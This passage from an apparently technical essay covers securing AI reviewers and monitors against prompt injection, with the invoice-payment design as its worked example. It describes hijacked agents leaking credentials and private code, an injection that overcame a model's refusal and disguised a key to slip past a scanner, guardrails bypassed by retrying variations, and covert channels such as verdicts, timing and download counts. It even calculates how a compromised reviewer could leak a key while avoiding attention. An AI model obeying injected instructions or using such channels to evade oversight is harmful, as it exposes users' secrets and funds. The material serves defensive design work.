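Anthropic's earlier finding that adding tool results made the classifier worse doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because the two additions were very different. Tool results contain whatever the agent read. Most of it is irrelevant to the decision, and an outsider may have written some of it. The later additions each supplied the answer to a question the classifier had to settle anyway.

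For example, one common command throws away every unsaved change in a project. It is harmless when there are no unsaved changes but can destroy a day's work when there are, and the command looks the same in both cases. Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes before such a command runs and passes the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to read the changes.

A project setting can hide new files from the usual check, so someone who controlled the project could make the folder look clean. Anthropic has Claude Code report new files regardless of that setting. When the agent sends code elsewhere, the classifier trusts destinations that were in the project's configuration when the session began, but not any the agent adds later. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could add an attacker's address and send code there.

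Blocking all tool results can also keep harmless facts from the reviewer. When Claude Code itself requests a review, the classifier doesn't receive tool results. If the main agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, the classifier therefore never gets the answer. Anthropic suggests that the user state it in a message. This works, but it relies on the user to supply one word that ordinary code could have provided.

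Claude Code has a better mechanism for this. A company can write a small program that runs after a tool call and adds a note, which the classifier reads as information from the application. For "job abc123", the program could look up the job's owner on the cluster and write "owned by the current user". That would give the classifier the fact it needs without showing it the search results. But if the program copied the search results into the note, the classifier would read any attacker's text in them as information from the application, which is worse than showing it the results directly.

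The same approach works for other decisions:

| What the reviewer must decide | Outside text that seems relevant | Trusted fact to add instead |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent cancel this job? | The job's name and description | Who owns the job |
| Will this command destroy work? | Everything the agent has read and printed | Whether there are unsaved changes |
| Could this upload leak code? | The project's description of itself | Whether the destination is public |
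| Is this the supplier's bank account? | The invoice and the email | Whether the account matches the register, and when it last changed |

In the last row, the trusted facts would improve all three designs. Even a reviewer like Codex's, which could check the register itself, might not do it, because Codex's reviewer rarely makes such checks and a convincing invoice could make one seem unnecessary.

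A designer can start by showing the reviewer only the user's request, the exact action and the relevant trusted facts, then test whether adding more reduces errors, starting with earlier tool calls and leaving tool results until last. Some decisions will still depend on what an outsider wrote. If a supplier disputes a late-payment charge, for example, a model or a person has to read the supplier's letter to judge whether it makes a good case, because no register contains that information.

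## Separating the model that reads from the part that decides

A designer can use a model with no tools to read a supplier's letter about a late-payment charge, and a separate part of the system that never sees the letter to decide whether to approve the payment.

Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. A privileged model takes the user's instructions, plans the task and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the privileged model needs an address from an email, it has the quarantined model find it. Ordinary code stores the answer under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can then tell the code to send a message to VAR1, and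 the code fills in the address. Hidden instructions in the email may hijack the quarantined model, but it cannot use tools, and the privileged model never receives its output. Chrome's critic uses part of this idea, since it never reads page content directly.

This is enough for moving data around. A reviewer has to know something about the content, though, and "VAR1" tells it nothing.

### Typed results

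*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model, or reader, may pass on an answer only if it has a restricted type. The answer may be a whole number, a decimal, true or false, or one choice from a list the designer wrote beforehand. A date can be sent as three small numbers. The reader may return several values at once but no free text, so the deciding part never receives a sentence it could treat as an instruction. The design also caps the length of any list the reader returns, because a long list of numbers could spell out a message.

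*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice among eight options carries three, and free text has no fixed limit. An amount of up to €100,000, counted in cents, has ten million possible values, or about 23 bits, which is too little for a useful instruction. Limiting the reading model's output to low-capacity types prevents an attacker from sending instructions to the deciding part, but the attacker can still send it false information. If a yes means "pay", the attacker only needs to make the reading model answer yes.

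Jacob and colleagues compared ordinary agents with agents split in this way:

| Task | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, split | Attacks that worked, ordinary | Attacks that worked, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

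The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review, and the scheduling agent received a list of time slots. Neither lost much that mattered. Instead of the bug report, the bug fixer received a bug type from a list of 52 and the file and line numbers of suspicious code, which reduced its successes by about a third.

The bug fixer also contained something close to a reviewer. A planner that had never seen the bug report wrote three repair plans, and a judge model that had seen it compared the plans and returned only the number of the best one. An attacker who hijacked the judge could make it pick the worst plan, but all three plans came from a model the attacker couldn't reach. A payment reviewer lacks this protection, because "approve" may release a payment that a hijacked main agent proposed.

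### The invoice reviewer in pseudocode

```
# 1. The reader sees the invoice. It has no tools.
claim = reader(invoice), returning only:
    amount     whole number of cents, 1 to 10,000,000
    currency   EUR, GBP or USD
    account    a bank account number in standard format

# 2. Ordinary code checks the types and finds the records.
if any value is missing, extra or badly formed:
    hold for a clerk and stop
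order    = purchase_orders[proposal.order_number]
supplier = supplier_register[order.supplier_id]

# 3. Ordinary code makes the comparisons.
order_open    = order is open and unpaid
amount_ok     = claim.amount and claim.currency fit the order
account_ok    = claim.account equals supplier.account
proposal_ok   = proposal.amount equals claim.amount
                and proposal.currency equals claim.currency
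                and proposal.account equals supplier.account

# 4. The deciding part sees four yes-or-no results.
verdict = decide(order_open, amount_ok, account_ok, proposal_ok)
          # approve, block or hold
```

Suppose a thief copies a real invoice for €4,800, changes the bank account and adds a story about the supplier changing banks. The reader extracts the thief's account number correctly, and the code finds that it differs from the register. The deciding part receives only the results that the order is open, the amount fits and the account doesn't match, so it holds the payment without ever receiving the story. Account numbers in some countries contain letters, but this is harmless because only code handles them after extraction.

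The code has to check the proposed payment as well as the invoice. The last comparison does this, but it is easy to leave out because the first three look like a complete check. Without it, hidden text could make the reader report the supplier's real account while the main agent proposes paying the thief's. The money would then go to the thief even though every value from the reader matched the records.

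Four yes-or-no results have only 16 combinations, so a designer can write down the verdict for each one, and step 4 doesn't need a model. A model becomes useful when the code also reports facts that call for judgement, such as an amount 3% above the order or an account that changed four days ago.

Some false claims will still pass. Suppose an order allows up to €10,000 for repairs, and the supplier does €6,000 of work but bills €9,000. The reader extracts €9,000 correctly, the number has the right type and is within the order's limit, and the account is genuine, so the company overpays by €3,000. Code could search the invoice for the figure, which would catch a figure the reader had invented, but not a false figure on the invoice. Catching that requires another record, such as a timesheet signed by the company's own staff.

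*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the same limit for dual-model agents in general. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. Jacob and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent deception by false information.

### Which design patterns suit a reviewer

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action once a model has read it. Their case studies are mostly about agents that do tasks, so the last column here shows how the patterns apply to a reviewer.

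| Pattern | How it works | Use in a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and sees no results | Good for the verdict |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Weak alone, because the text can still change an amount or account |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document, and code or another model combines the restricted answers | Good for batches |
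| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads, and another model acts | Good if the reader returns typed values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Seldom needed, because a programmer can write the program once |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes text that the model no longer needs | Useful before the reviewer writes an explanation |

In their map-reduce example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files, so a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files. A reviewer that read twenty invoices together would lose this protection, and hidden text in one supplier's invoice could make a rival's look fraudulent.

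Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. The pseudocode above combines two, with a typed reader for the invoice and an action selector for the verdict.

### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system built on the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model. It also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

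In the invoice system, a policy could make the payment tool accept an account number only if it came from the supplier register. The tool would reject a number from an invoice even if the digits were correct. A second policy could stop the reply tool from sending one supplier's prices to another supplier. The tags stay with the data when a model extracts it. In an email example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the recipient's address remains untrusted because the quarantined model took it from an untrusted message.

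Tags can miss some kinds of influence. Suppose the register lists two accounts for a supplier, and the program uses the second if the invoice says that the supplier has moved. Both accounts carry a trusted tag, but the invoice determines which one receives the money. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some such dependencies. Someone also has to write the policies, and *SPA* (2026) points out that the security of systems with such detailed policies depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

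Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL. They linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One database record contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent fetched the records safely. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user and emailed the data to the outsider. An invoice reader's summary could carry an injected instruction in the same way if it went into the deciding model's prompt.

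Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their tests across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels.

### What the separation costs

CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points when Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

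*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested CaMeL with Alibaba's Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with injection attacks. The attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, but task completion fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. In a timed sample, the average time per task rose about 13-fold, from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds. Li and colleagues had a reason to make CaMeL look slow, because they were comparing it with their own system, but their completion figures are similar to those of Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose own system extends CaMeL.

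The true drop in task completion could be larger, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on the tags, and policies also block some legitimate work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that enforcing policies in a similar system, using the older GPT-4o, lowered completion by a further 4.5 to 16.2 points, depending on the type of task.

The benefit also depends on the model. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but none of the 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still work. Even so, a company using a strong model with CaMeL would get measurably less work finished, in exchange for protection that this benchmark cannot detect.

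A reviewer should lose less than these agents did. Most of their failures happened because the program had to set its steps before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when something unexpected turned up. A payment reviewer answers the same question every time, so a programmer can write its steps once, test them on old invoices and have it send anything unusual to a clerk. There is little direct evidence for this argument, though. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor in which one role reads untrusted content and another decides the verdict, but leaves it out of the main comparison.

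One kind of failure in the maintenance tasks would probably also affect an invoice reader. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or different dates, and the program continued. Given a long email thread, the reader might return last month's amount. It should therefore return the invoice number too, so that code can check it read the right document.

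### SIEVE: code first, then a model

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which code checks each action first and a model reviews only those the code can't settle.

Before the task starts, a model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions draws up a graph of the expected tool calls. For each argument, the graph records where the value should come from:

- a fixed value in the request, such as $50;
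- a particular field in an earlier tool's output;
- somewhere in an earlier output, when the planner can't tell where.

Code then compares each proposed action with the graph. If the action fits and every argument has the expected value, the result is "pass" and the action runs without a model call. If the action or a value conflicts with the graph, the result is "deviation". If code can't determine the expected value, or the action fits several places in the graph, the result is "unresolved". Deviations and unresolved actions go to a model called the adjudicator.

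"Pass" means only that a value came from the expected source. If the graph takes the account number from the invoice instead of the register, the code will pass a thief's account without any model looking at it. Even a value in the user's request can be wrong. ToolFence uses similar source checks, and in one test its finest-grained checks accepted five of 285 unauthorised actions. All five came from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

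For actions that reach the adjudicator, SIEVE calculates a score:

score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Each input runs from 0 to 1. SIEVE approves the action if the score is 0.8 or above, blocks it if the score is 0.5 or below, and otherwise asks the user. The adjudicator supplies only the necessity rating, but that rating largely determines the result. A money transfer has a risk of 1, so even if relevance and source reliability are both 1, it needs a necessity rating of at least 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86, to be approved.

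Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentDojo and on AgentLure, where the user asks the agent to follow details in an outside document and the attacks imitate those details:

| Test | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, SIEVE | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, SIEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLure | 33.1% | 5.94% | 100% | 97.5% |
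| AgentDojo | 11.99% | 0.34% | 89.69% | 87.63% |

These losses are much smaller than CaMeL's, but SIEVE lacks CaMeL's strict separation. Under attack on AgentLure, the agent completed only 43.8% of its tasks, slightly less than the 47.5% it completed with no defence. When another model was given SIEVE's scoring rules and rewrote each injection once, the attack success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%, and a real attacker could try more than once.

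Checking with code first reduced adjudicator calls from 3.60 to 2.05 per task, with no loss in completed tasks. Liang and colleagues made this comparison only on tasks without attacks, so it doesn't show whether sending every action to the adjudicator would have been safer. Li and colleagues measured this for ToolFence, which also checks with code first. With Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 7.0% when a model judged every action. The full system also needed about a third as many calls to the judge.

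### What the model sees on escalation

SIEVE's adjudicator receives the user's request, the proposed call, source-labelled evidence from earlier in the task, and sometimes the main agent's reason for the action. OpenAI's Auto-review receives similar input. Under the adjudicator's instructions, evidence may supply facts but cannot authorise actions, so the protection depends on a model following that instruction while it reads the attacker's text. An attacker can reach the adjudicator just by causing an action that the graph didn't predict.

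A designer could keep SIEVE's order of work but send the adjudicator typed results instead of the evidence. For an invoice, these might be the four comparisons, the date the account last changed and the reader's choice from a list of reasons for the change. Liang and colleagues didn't test this version. It would probably resist injected instructions better, but it would also send more cases to a person.

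Separating the model that reads from the part that decides wouldn't have stopped the 19 attacks that beat SIEVE on AgentLure. Liang and colleagues found the same cause in all of them: the user had told the agent to follow an outside source, and the attacker had replaced that source's genuine content. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, and the altered event contained an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. The adjudicator approved this. It had no genuine version of the event to compare with, so neither a better model nor a stricter format would have helped. The system needed an authenticated copy of the event, or someone to check with its organiser.

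### Judgements that do not fit a type

The main objection to typed results is that many reviews depend on things that aren't numbers or dates. A reviewer needs the full text to judge whether a letter is threatening, whether a contract allows early termination or whether code is well written. Jacob and colleagues attribute the bug fixer's losses to this, and they found a format that worked even that well only after considerable testing.

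One design restricts only the reader's answer to a fixed type, so the reader can still weigh the whole text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that compares a proposed output with protected records and returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED, with no explanation, because an explanation could leak the records. This keeps the attacker's words away from everything downstream. But if the reader outputs "good case" for the late-payment letter, it has effectively made the decision and the deciding part only passes it on, so the attacker has to fool just one model. The separation still limits what else a hijacked reader can do, but it doesn't make the reader's judgement any more reliable.

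Breaking the judgement into smaller questions is often better. For the late-payment letter, the reader could return the invoice number, the due date the supplier relies on, and the type of argument from a fixed list. Code could then compare the dates with the contract record and the payment history. If the supplier says someone agreed to a different date by phone, the reader should choose "other" and the case should go to a clerk. Without an "other" option, the reader would have to put the letter in a category that doesn't fit.

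When there are many independent sources, the deciding part can also combine their scores so that no single source has much effect on the result. The shopping agent used the median score, so an attacker would need to control five of nine reviews to set it. Combining scores doesn't help when the only source is a single letter.

When text needs a human reader, the dual LLM pattern lets code show the stored text to a clerk without passing it through the deciding model. This works well for a drafted reply whose tone matters, since the clerk can read it in a few seconds.

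Code written by outsiders is the hardest case. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give for a coding agent, the agent sees outside code only as a formal description of its functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. That protects an agent that only needs to use the code, but a reviewer agent can't tell from such a description whether the code hides a back door. It has to read the code itself, including any comments meant to mislead it. Its approval should therefore never be enough to merge a change, though the designer can safely let it reject changes if a person checks the rejections.

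## Limiting the reviewer's tools, credentials and output

A reviewer that reads code or letters from outsiders may follow instructions written in them. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that attacks in earlier research had compromised models used only for defence. A designer can therefore assume that an attacker controls the reviewer and list what the attacker could read, change and send.

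GitHub makes a similar assumption in its Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents in response to events in a code repository, such as a new bug report. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse legitimate ones.

Suppose the company in the running example built its invoice reviewer in a hurry. The reviewer can search past payments, look things up on the web and add notes to payments, and it runs on a server that other programs also use. The list might look like this:

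| | Through its tools | Through the machine it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Every supplier's record and payment history | Keys and passwords in settings, other programs' files, logs |
| Change | Notes on payments | Files that other programs will use later |
| Send | Web requests, verdicts, explanations | Anything, to any address the network allows |

The last column is easy to forget because people rarely think of the machine as something they gave the reviewer. But GitHub warns that a hijacked agent able to run commands can search configuration files, logs and information about running programs for credentials.

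### An order for cutting access

1. Remove tools. If ordinary code supplies the comparisons with the supplier register, the invoice reviewer needs neither the payment search nor the web.
2. Make the remaining access read-only. A reviewer that only comments on code doesn't need permission to change it.
3. Replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones for a single item. A credential that opens one supplier's record for five minutes is of little use to a thief.
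4. Isolate every tool equally, since an attacker will use whichever tool has the weakest isolation.
5. Block network access, except the route to the model.
6. Keep other customers' secrets off the machine, in case the first five steps fail.

Removing a tool comes first because it also removes the tool's bugs and leaves no restriction to maintain. The last step matters most to a company that reviews work for many customers, because it determines whether a break-in affects one customer or all of them.

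An agent with read-only access to private data can still leak it if the agent can post publicly. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a test by the security company Noma on a GitHub Agentic Workflow that could read an organisation's private repositories and post public comments. Instructions hidden in a public request led the agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment, without needing write access to that repository. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by trying variations, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Noma recommends giving agents the minimum permissions and restricting what they can post publicly.

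An agent can also leak data through an approved website. Claude Code's web tool used to fetch any page on huggingface.co without asking the user. Anyone can publish AI models on that site, and it counts downloads, so a hijacked agent could signal data to an attacker through the files it requested, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. Approved sites should be ones where outsiders can't publish pages or observe the traffic, and most reviewers don't need any websites at all.

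The reviewer still has to reach its model, which normally requires a key. GitHub keeps that key in a separate proxy, a program that receives the agent's requests and forwards them to the model provider. The agent never holds the key, so a hijacked agent can't steal it, but it can keep using the model while it runs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* therefore warns against relying on the proxy to distinguish legitimate requests from those of other code in the agent's container.

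These restrictions have drawbacks, especially for agents that build and test software. GitHub found that such agents need many of the programs already installed on the machine, so it gives them a largely read-only view of the machine's files and hides selected parts. A payment reviewer that receives four facts and returns a verdict needs none of those programs, so its designer can be much stricter.

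### CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer that comments on proposed code changes. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security gained control of one of the company's production servers. They reported this to CodeRabbit in January 2025.

CodeRabbit could write to its customers' code, issues (bug reports and requests) and proposed changes. Its server held keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a database password and the private key CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub. With that private key, an attacker could have accessed any GitHub repository that a customer had opened to CodeRabbit, including private ones. They could have copied private code or replaced a project's downloads with malware.

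CodeRabbit advertised a million repositories under review. Some were probably on platforms the GitHub key couldn't access, but its GitHub app alone had more than 80,000 installations, each covering one or more repositories. The researchers tried the key on only a couple of installations to confirm that it worked.

GitHub's access tokens are short-lived, but that gave little protection here because anyone with the private key can keep requesting new ones. Designers who use short-lived credentials also have to protect the keys or services that issue them.

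The attack exploited RuboCop, one of dozens of conventional code-analysis programs that CodeRabbit runs alongside its model, and didn't need prompt injection. RuboCop could execute code from the change it was checking, and CodeRabbit was running it outside the sandbox. A more accurate model would not have prevented the attack, because CodeRabbit's model flagged the malicious change as a critical security risk and the server ran the code anyway.

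According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the affected credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. The company reports that an audit found no other service outside the sandbox, and that it added automatic checks to stop anyone deploying one there. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or used the flaw maliciously.

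That quick response fixed the unequal isolation. But Amiet argues that trying to stop every analysis program from running hostile code is hopeless, because there are dozens of these programs and they keep changing. He recommends assuming that hostile code will run, and giving it no secrets and little or no network access.

A separate service could also hold the GitHub key and give the reviewing machine a token for only the repository under review. The researchers had submitted their change to their own repository, so with this design the token they stole would have given them access to only that repository.

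### The Claude Code GitHub Action

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs a coding agent in a repository's automated jobs, for example to review proposed changes. The machine running the job may hold credentials for Anthropic, GitHub and cloud services. In 2026 Microsoft found that a hijacked agent could read some of these credentials.

Anthropic had anticipated part of the problem. When outsiders could trigger the job, the tool for running commands ran in a sandbox with secrets removed from its environment. However, the tool for reading files ran inside the main program, which still had the secrets, so that tool could retrieve the Anthropic key.

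This attack needed both the gap in isolation and a prompt injection, where text in an issue or comment had to get the agent to read the key and then reveal it. In Microsoft's laboratory test, the injected text overcame Claude's tendency to refuse to disclose credentials, and the agent altered the key enough that GitHub's automatic scan for leaked secrets missed it.

Each attack exposed the credentials of one job, so the potential damage was smaller than in the CodeRabbit case. The damage could have been greater if a company used the same key for many jobs, so Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow, with the fewest permissions possible and alerts for unusual use. It also recommends applying Meta's Rule of Two.

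Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 by blocking the reading tool from a list of sensitive system files. This protects only the listed files, so it is a narrower fix than giving both tools the same isolation. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reported that other researchers had also stolen credentials through the Claude Code workflow in Anthropic's own repository, and that Anthropic had issued several patches during the disclosure. The same researchers examined Google's and OpenAI's coding agents and warned that organisations could inherit the weaknesses by copying the vendors' default settings.

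### Checking tools without AI

Antivirus software had this problem long before AI reviewers did, because it has to open hostile files to check them. Ormandy (2016), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found that Symantec's antivirus engine opened files with the highest privileges available. On Windows, some of this work ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker could take over a computer by emailing the user a malicious file, because the engine scanned the file before anyone opened it. Ormandy recommended unpacking such files in a sandbox.

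In March 2026, Trivy, a tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities, contributed to a large theft. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the European Commission received the altered version through normal software updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's cloud accounts this way.

The attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the contents of some emails. The data related to websites hosted for up to 71 clients, at least 29 of which were EU bodies outside the Commission. The stolen key also gave control over other cloud accounts, but investigators found no sign that the attackers used it that way. CERT-EU recommends limiting the cloud permissions of automated software jobs and verifying updates to the tools those jobs use.

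Across the five cases, different changes would have done most to limit the damage:

| Case | Did it need prompt injection? | Most useful restriction |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | No, an analysis program ran the attacker's code | Keep the GitHub key off that machine |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | Yes, together with unequal isolation | Run the reading tool without access to secrets |
| GitLost | Yes | Deny the workflow access to private repositories |
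| Symantec | No, the engine only had to scan a file | Unpack files in a sandbox with few privileges |
| Trivy | No, attackers altered the scanner | Give the scanning job a weaker cloud key, or none |

Prompt injection played no part in three of the five, so a defence against it would not have prevented them. The same problem limits the otherwise good result from Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent. It labels every agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves between them, and applies fixed rules that allow an action, block it or ask the user. No attack succeeded in their tests, but they assume that the tools themselves are trustworthy, which RuboCop's placement and the altered copy of Trivy both contradict.

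### Separating the verdict from the action

A reviewer should not hold the credential needed to carry out what it approves. If the invoice reviewer could call the payment tool, an attacker who took over the reviewer could send any amount to any account, even if the main agent had proposed nothing. If the reviewer can only return a verdict, the attacker can approve only payments the main agent has already proposed, and a policy check can still refuse them.

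For the invoice system, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The main agent submits a proposed payment, and ordinary code saves a copy that neither agent can edit.
2. The reviewer reads the proposal and the trusted facts, and returns a verdict.
3. A policy check tests the saved proposal against fixed rules, such as whether the account is on the supplier register.
4. If both allow the payment, a separate program called the executor makes it. Only the executor holds the payment credential.

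The executor must use the saved copy. If it asked the main agent for the details again after approval, a hijacked agent could send a different account number. The policy check must also run whatever the reviewer decides, because that check stopped every unsafe action when Safin and colleagues replaced their reviewer with a compromised one.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows use much the same design. The main agent can read from GitHub but cannot write to it. A separate component stores the agent's requests to open issues or propose code changes. After the main agent finishes, a second agent examines the stored requests, any code changes and the original instructions. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and signs of prompt injection. GitHub's documentation states that this second agent has no write permission and that its only task is to return a pass or fail verdict. If it finds a threat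 or the check breaks down, the workflow stops without making the changes, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*.

A change that passes this review must also go through ordinary code, which checks that the workflow's author has allowed this type of change, limits how many changes the agent can make (three proposed code changes per run, for example) and removes unwanted content such as web addresses. Separate jobs then make the changes.

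GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires each of these jobs to have only the permissions it needs. A job that creates issues, for instance, can write issues but can't change code. The draft also prevents the agent from choosing which existing item to change unless the workflow's author explicitly allows it. By default, the target comes from the event that started the workflow, so an attacker's text can't redirect the action to another item.

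According to GitHub's website, the main agent "does not hold the authority to change" the repository. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, it lacks permission but still has some authority, because its requests are carried out if they pass the checks. The specification includes the caveat that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within the limits.

GitLost is an example of that remaining risk because the workflow allowed comments. Neither news report identifies the guardrails that failed, so the case doesn't show whether the second agent reviewed the comment and missed the leak. A rule against posting private data in public places would address the problem more directly. In March, four months before Noma's disclosure, GitHub said it planned controls based on whether a repository was public or private.

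The second agent also uses the same AI engine as the main agent by default, so the same text may mislead both. A workflow's author can choose a different engine or add conventional scanners, which don't follow instructions.

Delaying every write until the main agent finishes makes some work awkward. If the agent requests a new issue, it can't cite the issue's number in a later comment because the issue doesn't exist yet. GitHub handles this with temporary identifiers, which the writing job later replaces with real ones. An agent that needs to see the result of one change before deciding on the next would need a separate review for each step. Delayed writes work well for paying invoices, because one payment rarely depends on the result of another.

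### How much a verdict can leak

Even without tools or a network connection, a reviewer has an output, and a hijacked reviewer can use it to send data. A supplier, for example, can tell whether the company paid an invoice. As with a reader's typed results, the number of possible answers limits how much each verdict can carry:

bits per review = log₂(number of possible answers)

Dividing the length of a secret by this number, and rounding up, gives the fewest reviews needed to leak it. For a 128-bit key, the results are:

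| What the outsider can see | Most bits per review | Fewest reviews to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or block | 1 | 128 |
| One of eight reason codes | 3 | 43 |
| Free text | No fixed limit | 1 |

Free text needs only one review because the whole key fits in 32 ordinary characters.

A supplier that sends ten invoices a month would need more than a year to receive the key through approvals and refusals, or a little over four months through reason codes. If the company replaced the key every month, the supplier would get at most 10 bits of each key through approvals and refusals, or 30 through reason codes, which would leave far too many bits to guess.

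The fastest method would also be easy to notice. About half the bits in a random 128-bit key are 1s, so a reviewer that signalled each 1 with a refusal would block about 64 of the 128 invoices. If the attacker kept refusals to 2% to avoid attention, each verdict would carry at most −0.02 × log₂(0.02) − 0.98 × log₂(0.98), or about 0.14 bits, and leaking the key would take at least 900 reviews.

These figures are reassuring for long keys but not for short secrets. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so it could leak in 14 verdicts or five reason codes. One verdict can reveal whether the company plans to drop a supplier, because the answer is a single bit. The only reliable way to protect such a fact is to withhold it from the reviewer.

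The calculation also has to include everything else the outsider can observe. If a supplier can tell fast approvals and refusals from slow ones, each review can carry two bits, and leaking the key takes only 64 reviews. The company can hide the timing by sending all its payments and refusals together once a day. GitHub explicitly excludes such covert channels from its threat model. The download counter on Hugging Face is one example, since nobody had intended it to carry messages.

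GitHub's second agent returns three true-or-false answers, which carry three bits of information. But it also returns a list of written reasons with no fixed limit, and GitHub shows these in the error message when the check finds a threat. Designers of similar systems should check who can read that message, because the reasons could contain a secret from the material under review.

### Keeping reasons useful

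Removing the reasons altogether would make the main agent less useful. If it learns only that the reviewer blocked a payment, it may give up on a legitimate one or keep guessing what was wrong. The agents in OpenAI's snapshot often recovered after a denial, but they always had the reviewer's written reasons, so we can't tell from the snapshot how much the reasons helped.

Reason codes can preserve much of this help if the designer writes an explanation for each code in advance. The reviewer picks a code, and an ordinary program sends the main agent the matching explanation, such as "The order number is missing. Add it and submit the payment again." The reviewer still chooses only one of eight answers, so it can send no more than three bits, and the attacker's words can't reach the main agent this way.

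The reviewer's explanation should not tell the main agent how to get around a security check. If a payment's account doesn't match the one in the register, "Leave this payment for a clerk" is much safer than "Use an account that matches."

Fixed explanations won't cover every problem, so the list also needs an "other" code. The clerk who receives those cases can read the reviewer's own explanation in a protected record that the main agent and supplier can't open. If many cases get the "other" code for the same reason, the designer can add a code for it. Expanding the list from eight codes to 16 adds only one bit per review, but it reduces the minimum number of reviews needed to leak a 128-bit key from 43 to 32.

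Code review is harder, because developers want the comments as much as the verdict. A code such as "security problem" is little use without the line number and an explanation of how the problem arises. Software can remove web addresses and recognisable keys from the comments, but the altered key in Microsoft's test shows how a secret can get past such a filter. The designer should assume that anything the reviewer can read may appear in its comments, and should let it read only what everyone who reads those comments is allowed to see.

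## Testing the reviewer and deciding whether to keep it

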